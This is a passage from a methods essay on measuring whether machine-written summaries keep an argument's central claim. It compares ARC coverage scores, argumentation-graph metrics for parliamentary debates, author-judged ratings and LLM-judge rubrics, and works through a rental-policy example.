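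Some readers need more than the central claim. A council officer drafting the cap would want to know which districts it covers, and the passage never names them. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) uses a model to list what a reader with a given role and query needs from the source, then checks the summary for each item. Such a list can supplement the five questions but shouldn't replace them, because B would satisfy a reader who wants only evidence of harm from rentals.

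## Scoring whether the argument's structure survives

The five fixed questions separate a conclusion from its background only because a tester wrote them to do so. Two newer methods make this separation part of the scoring. Argument Representation Coverage (ARC) scores each part of an argument separately and averages the results. A method for parliamentary debates represents the arguments as a graph and checks whether the summary keeps the balance of arguments for and against each proposal.

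### How ARC scores a summary

Elaraby and Litman start with the sentences that belong in a summary, each labelled with its role, such as issue, reason or conclusion. GPT-4o splits each sentence into atomic facts, and an entailment check discards any fact the sentence doesn't support. A language model then checks each remaining fact against the machine summary and labels it as supported, missing or wrong.

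For a role *r* with a set of facts *F*ᵣ, the coverage in summary *S* is

ARC_role(*r*, *S*) = (1/|*F*ᵣ|) Σ δ(*f*, *S*),

where δ is 1 if the summary supports fact *f* and 0 if the fact is missing or wrong. The score for the whole summary is the average over the set *R* of roles:

ARC_score(*S*) = (1/|*R*|) Σ ARC_role(*r*, *S*).

In one example from Elaraby and Litman, a court upheld a warrant to search a house for weapons used in an attempted robbery. The model's summary mentioned the warrant but not the weapons or the robbery, so it covered one of the issue's three facts. It also covered one of the reason's three facts and all of the conclusion. The score is (0.33 + 0.33 + 1)/3 = 0.56.

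Every role has equal weight, however many facts it contains. The conclusion is therefore a third of the score here, but it would be a small fraction in a judgment with a dozen reasons. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization*, a follow-up from August 2026, includes a custody case with one issue, one conclusion and two reasons. Of the facts in the key, a very small model's summary conveyed only the ruling, that the mother got custody and primary care. It scored 0.25, whereas a summary that covered everything except the ruling would have scored 0.75. The total doesn't show whether the central claim survived, so a tester should report the conclusion's score next to it.

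The verifier can also misjudge whether a summary states the conclusion. In the same case, another summary scored 0.45, including full marks for the ruling. But the sentence the verifier accepted as stating who got custody says only that the trial judge decided custody. The sentence it accepted for primary care reports the mother's own testimony. Without credit for those two facts, the summary would have scored 0.20.

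For the rental passage, suppose the tester counts the recommendation and its two reasons as the roles that matter.

| Role | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation: cap licences; only in the two districts; don't ban rentals | 3/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 2/3 |
| Reason: the rent rise is confined to two districts | 1/1, loosely | 0/1 | 0/1 | 0/1 |
| Reason: a ban would cost other districts income | 0/1 | 0/1 | 0/1 | 0/1 |
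| **ARC score** | **0.67** | **0** | **0** | **0.22** |

This is the ranking a tester would want, but it depends on leaving the concessions out of the key. If the tester also counts sentences 1 and 2 as the issue, A scores 0.50, B scores 0.25 and D scores 0.17. B then ranks above D, although a reader of D at least learns that the author opposes a ban.

### What the models left out

Elaraby and Litman tested eight open-weight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on 1,049 Canadian legal opinions and 40 computer graphics papers. The prompt asked for a summary of a given length and didn't mention arguments. For the legal opinions, this was the length of the expert's summary. The table shows results for five of the models, with a DeepSeek reasoning model as the verifier.

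| Summariser | Legal opinions: ARC score | Facts missing | Facts wrong | Graphics papers: ARC score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.98 | | | 0.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.73 | 28% | 3% | 0.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.72 | 29% | 3% | 0.80 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.68 | 33% | 3% | 0.79 |
| Mistral 8B | 0.61 | 40% | 4% | 0.70 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.54 | 47% | 5% | 0.63 |

The human score of 0.98 on legal opinions is nearly guaranteed, because the key comes from the experts' own summaries. It shows that the verifier detects facts that are there, but a second lawyer summarising the same opinion would probably score lower. The graphics papers allow a fairer comparison, because their key comes from the papers themselves. The best models did about as well as people on these papers.

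The models missed 28% to 56% of the facts and got fewer than 6% wrong across both collections and both verifiers (GPT-4o scored all the papers and a sample of 100 opinions). A check for unsupported statements would therefore find only a small part of what was lost.

However, the distinction between "missing" and "wrong" is not sharp. One graphics paper claimed that its method had a useful property an earlier one lacked. The summary mentioned the property but not the comparison, and GPT-4o labelled the fact as wrong, although the summary had only omitted something. Another paper said its technique had slightly more overhead than the standard one. The summary called the overhead minimal, and GPT-4o labelled the fact as missing, although it explained that the summary overstated the technique's efficiency. Some of the facts labelled missing are probably overstatements like this one, but relabelling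 a few of them would not close the wide gap between the two rates.

Telling models to focus on the key arguments didn't reliably help. When Elaraby and Litman tried this with four of the models, two improved slightly on legal opinions (the better one from 0.68 to 0.70), and all four got worse on the graphics papers.

### Conclusions survived better than reasons

If summaries like B were typical, conclusions would be the part of an argument that models lose most often. In the legal opinions they were the part that models kept best. Elaraby and Litman compared roles with a bias score,

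β = (1 − ARC_role) / log(1 + *p*),

where *p* is the role's share of all the arguments in the document. A high β means that summaries cover the role poorly, and dividing by the logarithm adjusts for how common the role is. Conclusions had the lowest β, ahead of issues and reasons, and they were still the best covered without the adjustment.

The models still covered conclusions best when Elaraby and Litman looked only at cases where at least four-fifths of the arguments were in the first or last fifth of the text. Position could otherwise have explained the result, because the models took most of their content from the beginning and end of a document, and courts usually put their conclusions near the end. The result also held in comparisons between arguments of similar length.

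This is evidence against the worry that summarisers routinely drop the main point of a text, at least for court opinions. A reader of such a summary is more likely to learn who won without learning why. That can still mislead, since without the reason a lawyer can't tell whether the case applies to another client.

The finding may not extend to other kinds of argument. A court has to announce its decision, and usually does so in set phrases such as "appeal dismissed". A columnist can leave the central claim for the reader to infer, as most of the forum posts that Syed and colleagues studied did. β also compares roles only with one another, so it doesn't show how many summaries left out the ruling altogether.

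### Results for stronger models

All eight models were small, even by 2025 standards. In the follow-up, GPT-5-mini scored 0.74 on the same 1,049 opinions, barely above Qwen 2.5 7B's 0.73. There seem to be no published ARC scores for the strongest models of late 2026.

The follow-up was mainly about training. Its researchers trained smaller models on summaries of opinions written by Qwen3-14B, which raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 0.66 to 0.78. About ten training summaries were enough for most of the improvement. Training the same model on summaries by legal experts lowered its score to 0.53. Some of the expert-trained models wrote fluently about procedure or one side's allegations without reaching the court's decision, and one well-formed summary of 265 words scored zero.

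Errors of fact were more common in the follow-up. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model missed 30% of the facts and got 12% wrong. After training on Qwen3-14B's summaries, it missed 17% and got 9% wrong. Omissions were still more common than errors, but by a factor of two or three, compared with nearly ten in the earlier paper. The two papers tested different models, so it isn't clear whether the summaries were less accurate or the judging was stricter.

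The best evidence on larger models comes from a different test, *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026), which had 12 models summarise 100 American civil rights cases, some as long as several novels. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, all among the strongest of 2025. The researchers compared each summary with an expert's, using a checklist of 26 items such as the filing date, the remedy sought and the court's rulings. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. About 67% of the details in its summaries matched the expert's, but it included only 55% of the details that the expert did. For ten of the 12 models, the first figure was at least ten points higher than the second, so omission was the main failure here too.

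The checklist records facts about a case rather than roles in an argument, but its results on rulings are less reassuring than ARC's. The five best models scored above 0.6 (out of 1) on basic case details, legal grounds and the names of judges, but between 0.4 and 0.5 on rulings. This may be partly because a long lawsuit produces many rulings, and a summary that reports only some of them gets partial credit. Many of the cases were also still open, so had no final decision to report. For the longest cases, the experts wrote about 1,200 words, while most of the commercial models wrote 500 to 800, which would lower the models' coverage regardless of content.

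### Whether ARC agrees with experts

Elaraby and Litman compared ARC with older metrics on legal summaries that two experts had rated from 1 (no arguments covered) to 4 (all covered). They dropped 3 of the 90 summaries because the experts' ratings differed by more than a point. On the other 87, the experts agreed with a kappa of 0.61. The next table gives Kendall's tau, which is 1 if a metric and an expert rank the summaries identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. ROUGE-1 counts shared words. For SummaC and FActScore, they reversed the usual direction and tested whether the summary supports the salient arguments.

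| Metric | Average of both experts | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC, convolution version | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| SummaC, average version | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| FActScore | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| ARC with GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| ARC with DeepSeek | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.44 |

*SummaC compared individual sentences here.*

ARC came first by a small margin. With 87 summaries, the standard error of a single tau is about 0.07, the same as the gap between ARC with GPT-4o and plain word counting, though the metrics share some of that error because they scored the same summaries. The average version of SummaC agreed with the second expert slightly better than ARC with GPT-4o did. The DeepSeek result is probably slightly inflated, because it was the best of eight verifiers tried on these same summaries.

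The experts rated how many of the important arguments a summary covered, so these figures don't show how well any metric detects a missing central claim. Even if a word count ranks summaries nearly as well as ARC, ARC has the practical advantage of showing which role a summary lost and whether the facts are absent or wrong.

### Turning a debate into a graph

ARC treats each role separately and does not measure how one argument bears on another. Readers of a parliamentary debate mostly want to know those relations, because the speakers disagree and the debate as a whole has no author or thesis. In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026) build one graph from the transcript and another from the summary. Both graphs contain the provisions being debated. The speakers' arguments support or attack either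 a provision or another argument.

Each argument starts with a base score between 0 and 1, and the arguments that bear on it then raise or lower this to give its strength. Cunningham and colleagues give provisions a base score of 0.5, so that only the arguments decide which way they lean, and give speakers' arguments 0.2. They calculate strengths with the DF-QuAD rule, which comes from Rago, Toni and colleagues, in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) writes the rule with products, which makes it easy to work out by hand:

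1. Combine the supporters' strengths into *s*⁺ = 1 − Π(1 − strength). Each extra supporter adds something, but less than the one before.
2. Combine the attackers' strengths into *s*⁻ in the same way.
3. If support is greater, raise the base score *b* to *b* + (1 − *b*)(*s*⁺ − *s*⁻). Otherwise lower it to *b* − *b*(*s*⁻ − *s*⁺).

Two of their metrics compare the strengths in the two graphs. Balance-consistency is the share of provisions whose strength is on the same side of 0.5 in both, so that a provision with net support in the debate still has it in the summary. Epsilon-accuracy, which is stricter in most cases, is the share of provisions whose strength in the summary is within a set distance, here 0.1, of their strength in the debate.

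For the rental passage, take "ban rentals" as the proposal. Sentences 1 and 2 support it, sentences 4, 5 and 6 attack it, and sentence 3 is neutral. The combined support is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 and the combined attack is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. The proposal's strength is therefore 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.128 = 0.436, a slight lean against a ban. (Sentences 4 and 5 could instead support sentence 6, since they are reasons for it. The result is the same.)

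| Text | For a ban | Against a ban | Strength | Same side as the passage? | Within 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | Rents, noise | Two districts, lost income, recommendation | 0.436 | | |
| A | None | Recommendation, local harm | 0.32 | Yes | No |
| B | Rents, noise | None | 0.68 | No | No |
| C | None | None | 0.50 | No | Yes |
| D | None | Recommendation | 0.40 | Yes | Yes |

B, which passes an ordinary consistency check, reverses the balance, and both metrics catch it.

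The stricter metric is misleading for the other three summaries. A fails by a small margin because it leaves out the concessions and so sounds more one-sided than the column. C passes because it contains no arguments, so the proposal keeps its starting value, which happens to be close to its value in the passage. D passes both tests even though it extends the recommendation to every city, because the graph records which side an argument supports but not how widely it applies. For a short text with one author, balance-consistency is the more useful of the two metrics.

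### Two debates in the European Parliament

Cunningham and colleagues tried the method on two debates that took place between 2006 and 2008. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku, each summarised both debates.

| | Debate 1: Sonnet | Debate 1: Haiku | Debate 2: Sonnet | Debate 2: Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI score | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Balance-consistency | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
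| Epsilon-accuracy | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

In the first debate, Haiku's summary did better on the NLI score, but Sonnet's did better on both graph metrics. In the second, Sonnet's did better on all three measures. One disagreement in two comparisons is weak evidence that NLI scores rank summaries wrongly, but it shows that a summary can be better supported by its source and still represent who opposed what less accurately.

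Even the best of the summaries kept only about half of the provisions on the right side of the midpoint. But the metric is severe when a debate is evenly split, because a tiny shift in strength can move a provision across the midpoint. The researchers print strengths for seven provisions, all from the second debate, and four of these round to 0.50.

Provision 15 in that debate called for the EU and its member states to continue a programme called Better Regulation. Its strength was 0.47 in the transcript, 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's. Sonnet's small shift fails balance-consistency but passes epsilon-accuracy, while Haiku's is a real distortion. Haiku's summary contained three arguments for the provision and one against, while Sonnet's contained five for and six against. Three arguments for and one against would by themselves raise the strength only to 0.64, so the rest of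 the rise must come from other sentences in the summary that strengthened the supporting arguments or weakened the opposing one.

Other studies have found that summaries lose dissent. According to *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), language models tend to under-represent minority positions when they summarise public consultations. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that European Parliament summaries under-represented whoever spoke in the middle of a debate. Summarising in stages reduced this bias.

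### How far to trust the graph

Part of the distortion may come from the arithmetic. Suppose that 40 arguments support a provision and 20 attack it, each with a strength of 0.2. Each side's combined value is then close to 1, so the two nearly cancel, and the provision's strength is 0.506. A summary that keeps a tenth of each side, four for and two against, gives 0.615. It fails a tolerance of 0.1 even though it preserves the two-to-one ratio. The debates in the researchers' collection contain between 107 and 198 arguments each, so transcripts will tend to look more evenly balanced than their summaries.

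Simple counts don't have this problem. Cunningham and colleagues also report the average share of arguments that favour each provision. In the second debate it was 50% in the transcript, 52% in Sonnet's summary and 65% in Haiku's, so Haiku did drop more of the opposition. Sonnet's average hardly changed, but the scores for four of the seven printed provisions rose to between 0.78 and 0.90 in its summary. Length may explain some of that rise. An average can also hide errors that cancel out, so a tester should look at the counts for each provision.

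The graph also depends on labels that people find hard to agree on. Three coders with expertise in EU politics labelled 481 pairs of arguments as support, attack or neither, with two coders per pair. They agreed 77% of the time, with kappas between 0.30 and 0.54. To save money, the researchers built their graphs with Claude Haiku 4.5, which matched the human labels 68% of the time, compared with 74% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the labels for provision 15 look generous. One sentence labelled as support says that Europe must invest in education and research, and one labelled as an attack says that politicians nearly always waste money. Neither mentions the Better Regulation programme, so the provision's strength may partly reflect how speakers felt about the resolution as a whole.

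In a small graph, one label can change the result. Sentence 3 of the rental passage reports that several cities have banned rentals, which an annotator could reasonably label as support for a ban. The passage would then have three arguments on each side and a strength of 0.5. Summary A would fail both metrics, and summary C, which omits what the author wants, would pass both.

This happens because the graph gives the columnist's concessions the same weight as the columnist's own view. Equal weighting is reasonable in a debate, where different people hold the opposing views, but not for a text by one author. The framework lets arguments have different base scores, so a tester can give the central claim a higher one. With base scores of 0.6 for sentence 6 and 0.2 for the rest, the passage scores 0.37 even if sentence 3 supports a ban, and A is back on the right side. To do this, the tester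 must identify the central claim before drawing the graph.

The choice of base score mattered less in the parliamentary debates. Changing it from 0.2 to 0.15 or 0.25 moved some scores by as much as 0.15, but Sonnet's summaries still scored higher than Haiku's on both metrics in both debates. Errors in the labels are harder to rule out. A tester could measure their effect by having two models each build a graph of the same transcript and scoring one graph against the other. If the two graphs agree on only half the provisions, a summary could score 0.5 without having lost anything.

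## Asking the author

In the graph of the rental passage, one score depended on whether sentence 3, about bans in other cities, supports a ban. The columnist would know, because authors know which of their sentences are concessions, which limits they set on purpose, and which claim the rest is meant to support, even if they never state that claim. Other readers have to infer these things, so an author-judged evaluation asks the writer of the source to rate its summaries.

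Authors also judge summaries quickly because they already know the text. In *Reading Subtext* (Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), writers took 5 to 10 minutes to rate the summaries of one of their own stories, while the researchers needed 60 to 90 minutes to read a story and review its summaries. But an author working from memory may compare the summary with the text they meant to write rather than the one they wrote.

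### Nine writers and 25 stories

Subbiah and colleagues recruited nine skilled writers, eight of them with writing degrees, who supplied 25 short stories. The researchers chose stories that had never been online because a model might repeat a critic's reading of a published story from its training data. They asked GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B to summarise each story in about 400 words and include some analysis. Claude refused to summarise two stories because of their content.

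The writers scored each summary from 1 to 4 on four qualities: coverage of the important plot points, faithfulness to the story's details, coherence, and analysis of the themes. A summary could get full marks on analysis only if it touched on something the writer "hoped to communicate". The analysis score comes closest to testing whether a summary keeps the central claim, although a story seldom argues for one.

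| Quality | GPT-4 | Claude 2.1 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 3.48 (56%) | 3.17 (39%) | 2.40 (12%) |
| Faithfulness | 3.12 (44%) | 2.65 (30%) | 1.92 (8%) |
| Coherence | 3.52 (60%) | 3.41 (59%) | 3.08 (32%) |
| Analysis | 3.40 (56%) | 3.26 (43%) | 2.76 (20%) |

*Writers' average scores out of 4, with the share of summaries that got full marks.*

Faithfulness was the weakest quality for all three models, and more than half of each model's summaries got less than full marks for it. Subbiah and colleagues describe this as faithfulness mistakes in over 50% of summaries. Their description is slightly too strong, because a score of 3 meant that the summary was mostly accurate but left some details unclear.

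Even summaries that got full marks for faithfulness could contain errors. Seven of the writers also highlighted individual errors across 69 summaries. Those with full marks for faithfulness contained 0.89 faithfulness errors on average, about the same as those that scored 3. The writers gave their scores before they highlighted anything, so they may have noticed some of the errors only on the second pass.

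Many of the errors came from missed subtext. One story conveys its narrator's death on a mountain with the words "The cold settled into me", but in the summary the narrator decides to stay at the summit. Another narrator, who claims to want a small, normal life, says that his new love interest is just like him and loves travelling. GPT-4's summary presented their shared desire for a simple life as fact. All three models scored 0.15 to 0.40 points lower on the ten stories with unreliable narrators. The closest thing to this in an argument is irony, or a view the author voices but doesn't hold.

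Some omissions were also serious. Claude left out one narrator's debt from a medical crisis, which explained why she desperately needed money. Another writer complained that a summary "completely misses the fundamental thread" of the story, the equivalent in fiction of losing an argument's central claim.

These results are about fiction and about models that their makers have long since replaced. The writers had no human-written summaries to rate, so there is no baseline for how often a careful human reader would have earned full marks. The writers also knew that all the summaries came from machines.

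Subbiah and colleagues also put the writers' four questions to GPT-4 and Claude. GPT-4's scores correlated with the writers' at 0.46 for coverage, 0.37 for faithfulness, 0.21 for analysis and 0.18 for coherence. Claude's correlations were all 0.18 or lower, and it gave 85% of the summaries full marks for faithfulness, while the writers gave full marks to 27%. The entailment checkers' correlations on faithfulness were also lower than GPT-4's, at 0.20 for MiniCheck and −0.04 for AlignScore. The question on analysis was poorly suited to the models, because it still referred to what "you hoped to communicate as the writer". But that doesn't explain the poor results on faithfulness, which a model can check against the story.

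### Authors of research papers

Very few researchers have asked authors to judge machine summaries of texts that argue for something. In *Generative AI as a Tool for Environmental Health Research Translation*, Anderson, Kanneganti et al. (2023) used five papers by their colleagues and collaborators at the University of Louisville. ChatGPT wrote four texts about each paper: a 500-word summary of the findings, a summary at an eighth-grade reading level, a statement of the most important finding, and an account of the real-world impacts. One author of each paper rated all four from 1 (poor) to 5 (good). The instructions described the texts only as summaries of the author's work and didn't mention AI.

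The average rating was 3.9, from five people and 20 short texts in total. Statements of the most important finding scored highest, at 4.1, and general summaries scored lowest, at 3.4. This suggests that when asked for the main finding, ChatGPT could often name one that the author recognised, and that a general request was less reliable. The evidence is weak, though, because each of these two averages comes from only five ratings.

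The authors caught errors that an outsider could easily miss. One text linked wellbeing to cardiovascular disease, while the study had linked it to the risk of disease. Another mentioned questions about pollution and greenery around people's homes that were not in the study. Anderson and colleagues conclude that authors are well suited to judging accuracy but may not be the best judges of other qualities. Two authors objected that the language was too technical for the public, but they were guessing at what other people would find difficult.

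Later studies have used other raters, such as the community members in *Plain Language Summarization of Environmental Health Research Using Generative AI* (2026). No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have had authors systematically rate summaries of their own scholarly or argumentative texts. Meanwhile, publishers have begun to put AI summaries next to authors' abstracts, and some authors have judged these summaries without being asked.

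### The ACM's summaries and Elsevier's questions

In December 2025 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing, added AI summaries to the pages of papers in its Digital Library. Visitors saw the summary first and had to select a tab to read the author's abstract. An author who posts as wilbowma checked several summaries, wrote that all of them contained "subtle inaccuracies" that could easily mislead even experts, and urged other authors to check theirs. The post didn't list the errors. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder also objected, in a widely shared post, that the summaries had displaced the abstracts.

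The ACM had said that it regularly audited the summaries for errors, and it invited feedback. Soon after the complaints, it made the abstract the default again, and it now labels each AI summary and gives its creation date. This account comes from *If LLMs can write abstracts, what's our job?* (Nelson, 2026). Nelson sits on the ACM's Digital Libraries Board, which had no warning that AI summaries would become the default, and calls that default "a terrible idea". The summaries have continued. In March 2026, *SciSummary Partners with ACM to Bring AI Summarization to 300,000+ Research Papers* (Heckel, 2026) announced that the company SciSummary was processing more than 300,000 papers for the library.

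Nelson offers two explanations for the strength of the reaction. The first is a version of the uncanny valley, the unease people feel at a figure that is almost human. Authors don't mind software that extracts keywords or translates, but a machine-written rival to the abstract is too similar to their own work, and they will find fault with its phrasing even if it has no real errors. The second is the Gell-Mann amnesia effect, in which people notice a news outlet's mistakes about their own field and then trust the outlet about everything else.

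Whether a tester can rely on authors' judgments depends on which explanation is right. If the uncanny valley causes the complaints, authors are too harsh and will reject some accurate summaries. If the amnesia effect causes them, authors are about right and other readers are too lenient. Nelson calls the evidence anecdotal, and complaints alone can't show which explanation is right, since satisfied authors rarely post about their summaries.

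*AI summary ‘trashed author’s work’ and took weeks to be corrected* (Times Higher Education, 2025) describes an earlier case, in which anyone could check the error. Doctoral student Madison Williams-Hoffman had published a paper on radioactive particles left by British atomic tests off Western Australia. In March 2025, she found that the publisher, Elsevier, had added AI-generated questions and answers below the abstract. They described the study as based on three measurements, when it had 51. The AI had apparently mixed up her methods with those of earlier research she cited.

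This error left the paper's conclusion unchanged but removed the support for it. Williams-Hoffman said that she would "toss" a paper in her field that had analysed only three samples. An entailment checker might not have caught the mistake either, because her paper may describe the earlier research in a sentence that seems to support the wrong number.

Getting a correction took several weeks and many messages, and Elsevier then removed the whole section without telling her. Elsevier said the feature was a short trial with human oversight and that it had labelled the answers as AI-generated. One of her colleagues found similar mistakes about his own paper and never got a reply from the journal.

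Nelson suggests letting authors edit the ACM's summaries, although many authors in a catalogue that goes back to 1954 can't be reached. If the ACM also asked "Does this summary state your main claim correctly?" on the edit page, it would soon have far more authors' answers than the two studies above collected.

### Whether authors judge fairly

Authors may rate a summary lower because a machine wrote it. The closest recent evidence comes from readers who had not written the papers. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed 69 people with some training in machine learning or related subjects three kinds of abstract: the original, a version edited by Llama 3.1 8B, and one the model wrote from the full paper. About half saw a label giving the source, and the others had to guess it.

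The guessers did no better than chance. They were right about 35 of 98 abstracts and recognised only 3 of the 33 that the model had written from scratch. The next table shows how much participants trusted each kind of abstract, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Abstract | Source hidden | Source shown |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Edited by the model | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by the model | 0.51 | 0.54 |

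Trust in the other two kinds of abstract was much higher when the abstracts were labelled, while trust in the model's own abstracts was no lower. This moved the model's abstracts from first place to last, though the groups were small and the change of order could be due to chance. Akpinar and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people rated identical texts higher when they were labelled "Human".

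Readers who guessed at authorship gave higher marks for conciseness and engagement, though not for trust, to abstracts they believed a person had written. But they attributed only ten abstracts entirely to AI, too few for a firm comparison. They may also have guessed that a person wrote an abstract because they found it concise and engaging. None of these readers had a stake in the papers, so an author's resentment could well be stronger.

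The obvious remedy is to hide the source, as Anderson and colleagues did, but this works only if raters can't tell which summaries came from a machine. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), reviewers saw an expert's summary alongside summaries by three models. They identified the expert's in 64% of 50 attempts, compared with about 25% expected by chance. Some said that experts and AI made different kinds of error. An author, who knows the text well, may notice such differences even more easily. A tester should therefore ask authors to guess each summary's source after they finish rating, and check whether they rated the summaries they attributed to a machine more harshly.

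Authors may also judge a summary by what they meant rather than what they wrote, and hiding the source doesn't prevent this. Comparing an author's judgment with a second reader's statement of the claim, written from the text alone, can show when it happens. Authors aren't always strict about their intentions, though. One of Subbiah and colleagues' writers praised a summary for analysis "that even I—the writer—hadn't done".

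The shortage of authors is harder to fix. A text usually has one author, or a few who worked closely together, so a tester can't collect ten independent author verdicts on its summary. Anderson and colleagues could not measure agreement between raters because each paper had only one. Where a paper has several authors, two of them could rate the summaries separately. Authors who reply to requests for ratings may also differ from those who don't, particularly if they reply because they are angry.

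### How reliable the alternatives are

Author-judged tests look less flawed when compared with the usual alternative, a small panel of hired or volunteer raters. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 language-technology conference papers that used people to evaluate long generated texts. Half of the papers reported seven or fewer of 20 basic facts about the evaluation, such as who the raters were and what instructions they had. The papers most often used three raters, and only 46% of the papers reported how far the raters agreed. No paper had calculated in advance how many samples it needed. The ratings may still have been sound, but readers often can't check.

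Raters may also apply a looser standard than researchers assume. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether people who give one label to a whole summary require the source to support every sentence. They had five language models judge each sentence separately in four collections of human-labelled summaries, then compared the human labels with two predictions, one based on the average sentence judgment and the other on the worst sentence.

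In two of the collections, the average predicted the human labels better for all five models that judged the sentences. In the other two, it did so for three of the five. People therefore seem to pass some summaries because most of the sentences are right. Model errors could produce a similar pattern, so an annotator checked 78 sentences that all five models had rejected in summaries that people had passed. The annotator agreed that 61 were unsupported.

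Subbiah and colleagues' writers gave full marks to summaries with errors, which fits this pattern, so authors are probably lenient too. This leniency matters a great deal for a central claim. If only the recommendation is wrong in a five-sentence summary, a rater who averages across the sentences will pass it.

Experienced researchers can also disagree about how good a summary is. In *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry*, Parkington, Joseph and colleagues (2026) had four of them read ten articles in depth and then rate 47 unlabelled summaries of those articles, some by people and others by GPT-5. They rated each summary from 0 to 10 for overall quality and accuracy. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for none, was 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.47 to 0.43.

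The raters may have agreed so little partly because the summaries were similar in quality, with each source's average score between 6.95 and 8.06. The question was also vague, so one researcher could give most weight to missing detail and another to a wrong number. Raters in Liu and colleagues' study, described earlier, agreed far more about whether a summary contained a listed fact than about its general coverage, so authors should also be asked a narrow question.

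### A protocol for author-judged tests

A test of this kind could run as follows.

1. **The author writes the reference claim.** This happens before the author sees any summary. The author rereads the text, states the claim with its scope and strength, and marks the passages that express or imply it. Another reader writes down the claim independently.
2. The tester collects the machine summaries and adds one by a person who has read the text but didn't write it. All the summaries have the same length and format, carry no labels and appear in random order.
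3. For each summary, the author answers yes or no to one question: "Would you accept this as a statement of your claim?" An author who says no then chooses a reason. The claim may be missing, reversed, too broad, too narrow, too certain, too hedged or buried under other material, or the summary may suggest the opposite.
4. Only after that does the author rate other qualities, mark individual errors and guess which summaries came from a machine.

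The human-written summary shows how demanding the authors are. If they reject a fifth of the human summaries, a machine whose summaries they also reject a fifth of the time is doing as well as a person. Two earlier studies also mixed human and machine summaries. Parkington and colleagues included human summaries without labels. In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025) ran a blinded comparison of 18 human summaries of medical reviews with 18 by ChatGPT-4o. Neither team asked the source texts' authors whether they accepted a summary as a statement of their claim.

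For the rental passage, the columnist would presumably accept summary A and reject B for suggesting the opposite, C for lacking the claim and D for being too broad. The author can also choose "buried under other material" to report a shift of emphasis, which the entailment tests and the five fixed questions both miss.

A test with few authors gives only a rough figure. If 25 authors each judge one machine summary and 20 accept it, the 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate runs from about 61% to 91%. That is precise enough to identify a summariser that often loses the claim, but not to tell two good ones apart. The authors' verdicts may be more useful for checking a cheaper method, such as a model judge, by counting how often it accepts a summary that the author rejected.

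## Using a language model as judge, and correcting for its mistakes

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or labels a text by following instructions in its prompt. It can check thousands of summaries for which no author or expert is available, and it can give reasons for its verdicts. A tester has to measure how often the judge is wrong before using its verdicts to estimate the summaries' error rate.

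### A rubric that asks only about the claim

The judge needs three texts: the source, the reference claim with its fields, and one summary. A short prompt could read:

> Decide whether this summary tells its reader the author's main claim. Ignore style, length and any error that doesn't affect that claim. First, copy the words in the summary that state the claim, or write "none" if there are none. Next, compare those words with the reference claim's proposition, stance, scope and strength, using the source only to check what the author meant. Then answer "kept", or give every label that applies: missing, reversed, too broad, too narrow, too certain, too hedged, wrongly attributed, buried under other material, suggests the opposite. If two fair readings of the summary would get different labels, write "ambiguous" and describe both readings.

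Any label in step 3 other than "kept" counts as a flag. Most of the labels match the reasons authors can choose in the author protocol, so the tester can compare the two sets of verdicts. For the rental passage, A should get "kept", B "missing" and "suggests the opposite", C "missing", and D "too broad".

Step 1 guards against an error that ARC's verifier made in the custody case, where it marked a ruling as present in a summary that didn't state it. A program can check that the copied words occur in the summary, and a person can quickly see whether they state the claim.

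A judge given a rubric might not follow it. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, reports that judges often mistake polished presentation for substance and don't apply rubrics as strict rules.

### Counting matches with a written key

Judges seem to do better when they count matches with an answer key than when they rate quality. Altemeyer, Eger and colleagues (2025), in *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models*, tested this on lists of the main points that many people had made for or against a proposal, such as abandoning school uniforms. They prompt GPT-4o mini to count how many points in a reference list also appear in the machine's list, then divide by the length of the reference list to get a coverage score. With a second prompt, the model counts distinct statements, to penalise repetition. They average both scores over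 ten runs.

Four experienced annotators did the same counting for 126 machine summaries on three debate topics. The model's coverage scores correlated at 0.77 with the annotators' average, compared with 0.54 for the best earlier metric. The 0.77 comes from the best of nine temperature settings, but the worst still reached 0.73.

Like other coverage scores, this one can't replace a test of whether a summary keeps the central claim, especially since a list of many people's arguments has no single thesis to lose. Asking the judge a narrow question about a written key is worth copying.

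### Making judges defend opposite verdicts

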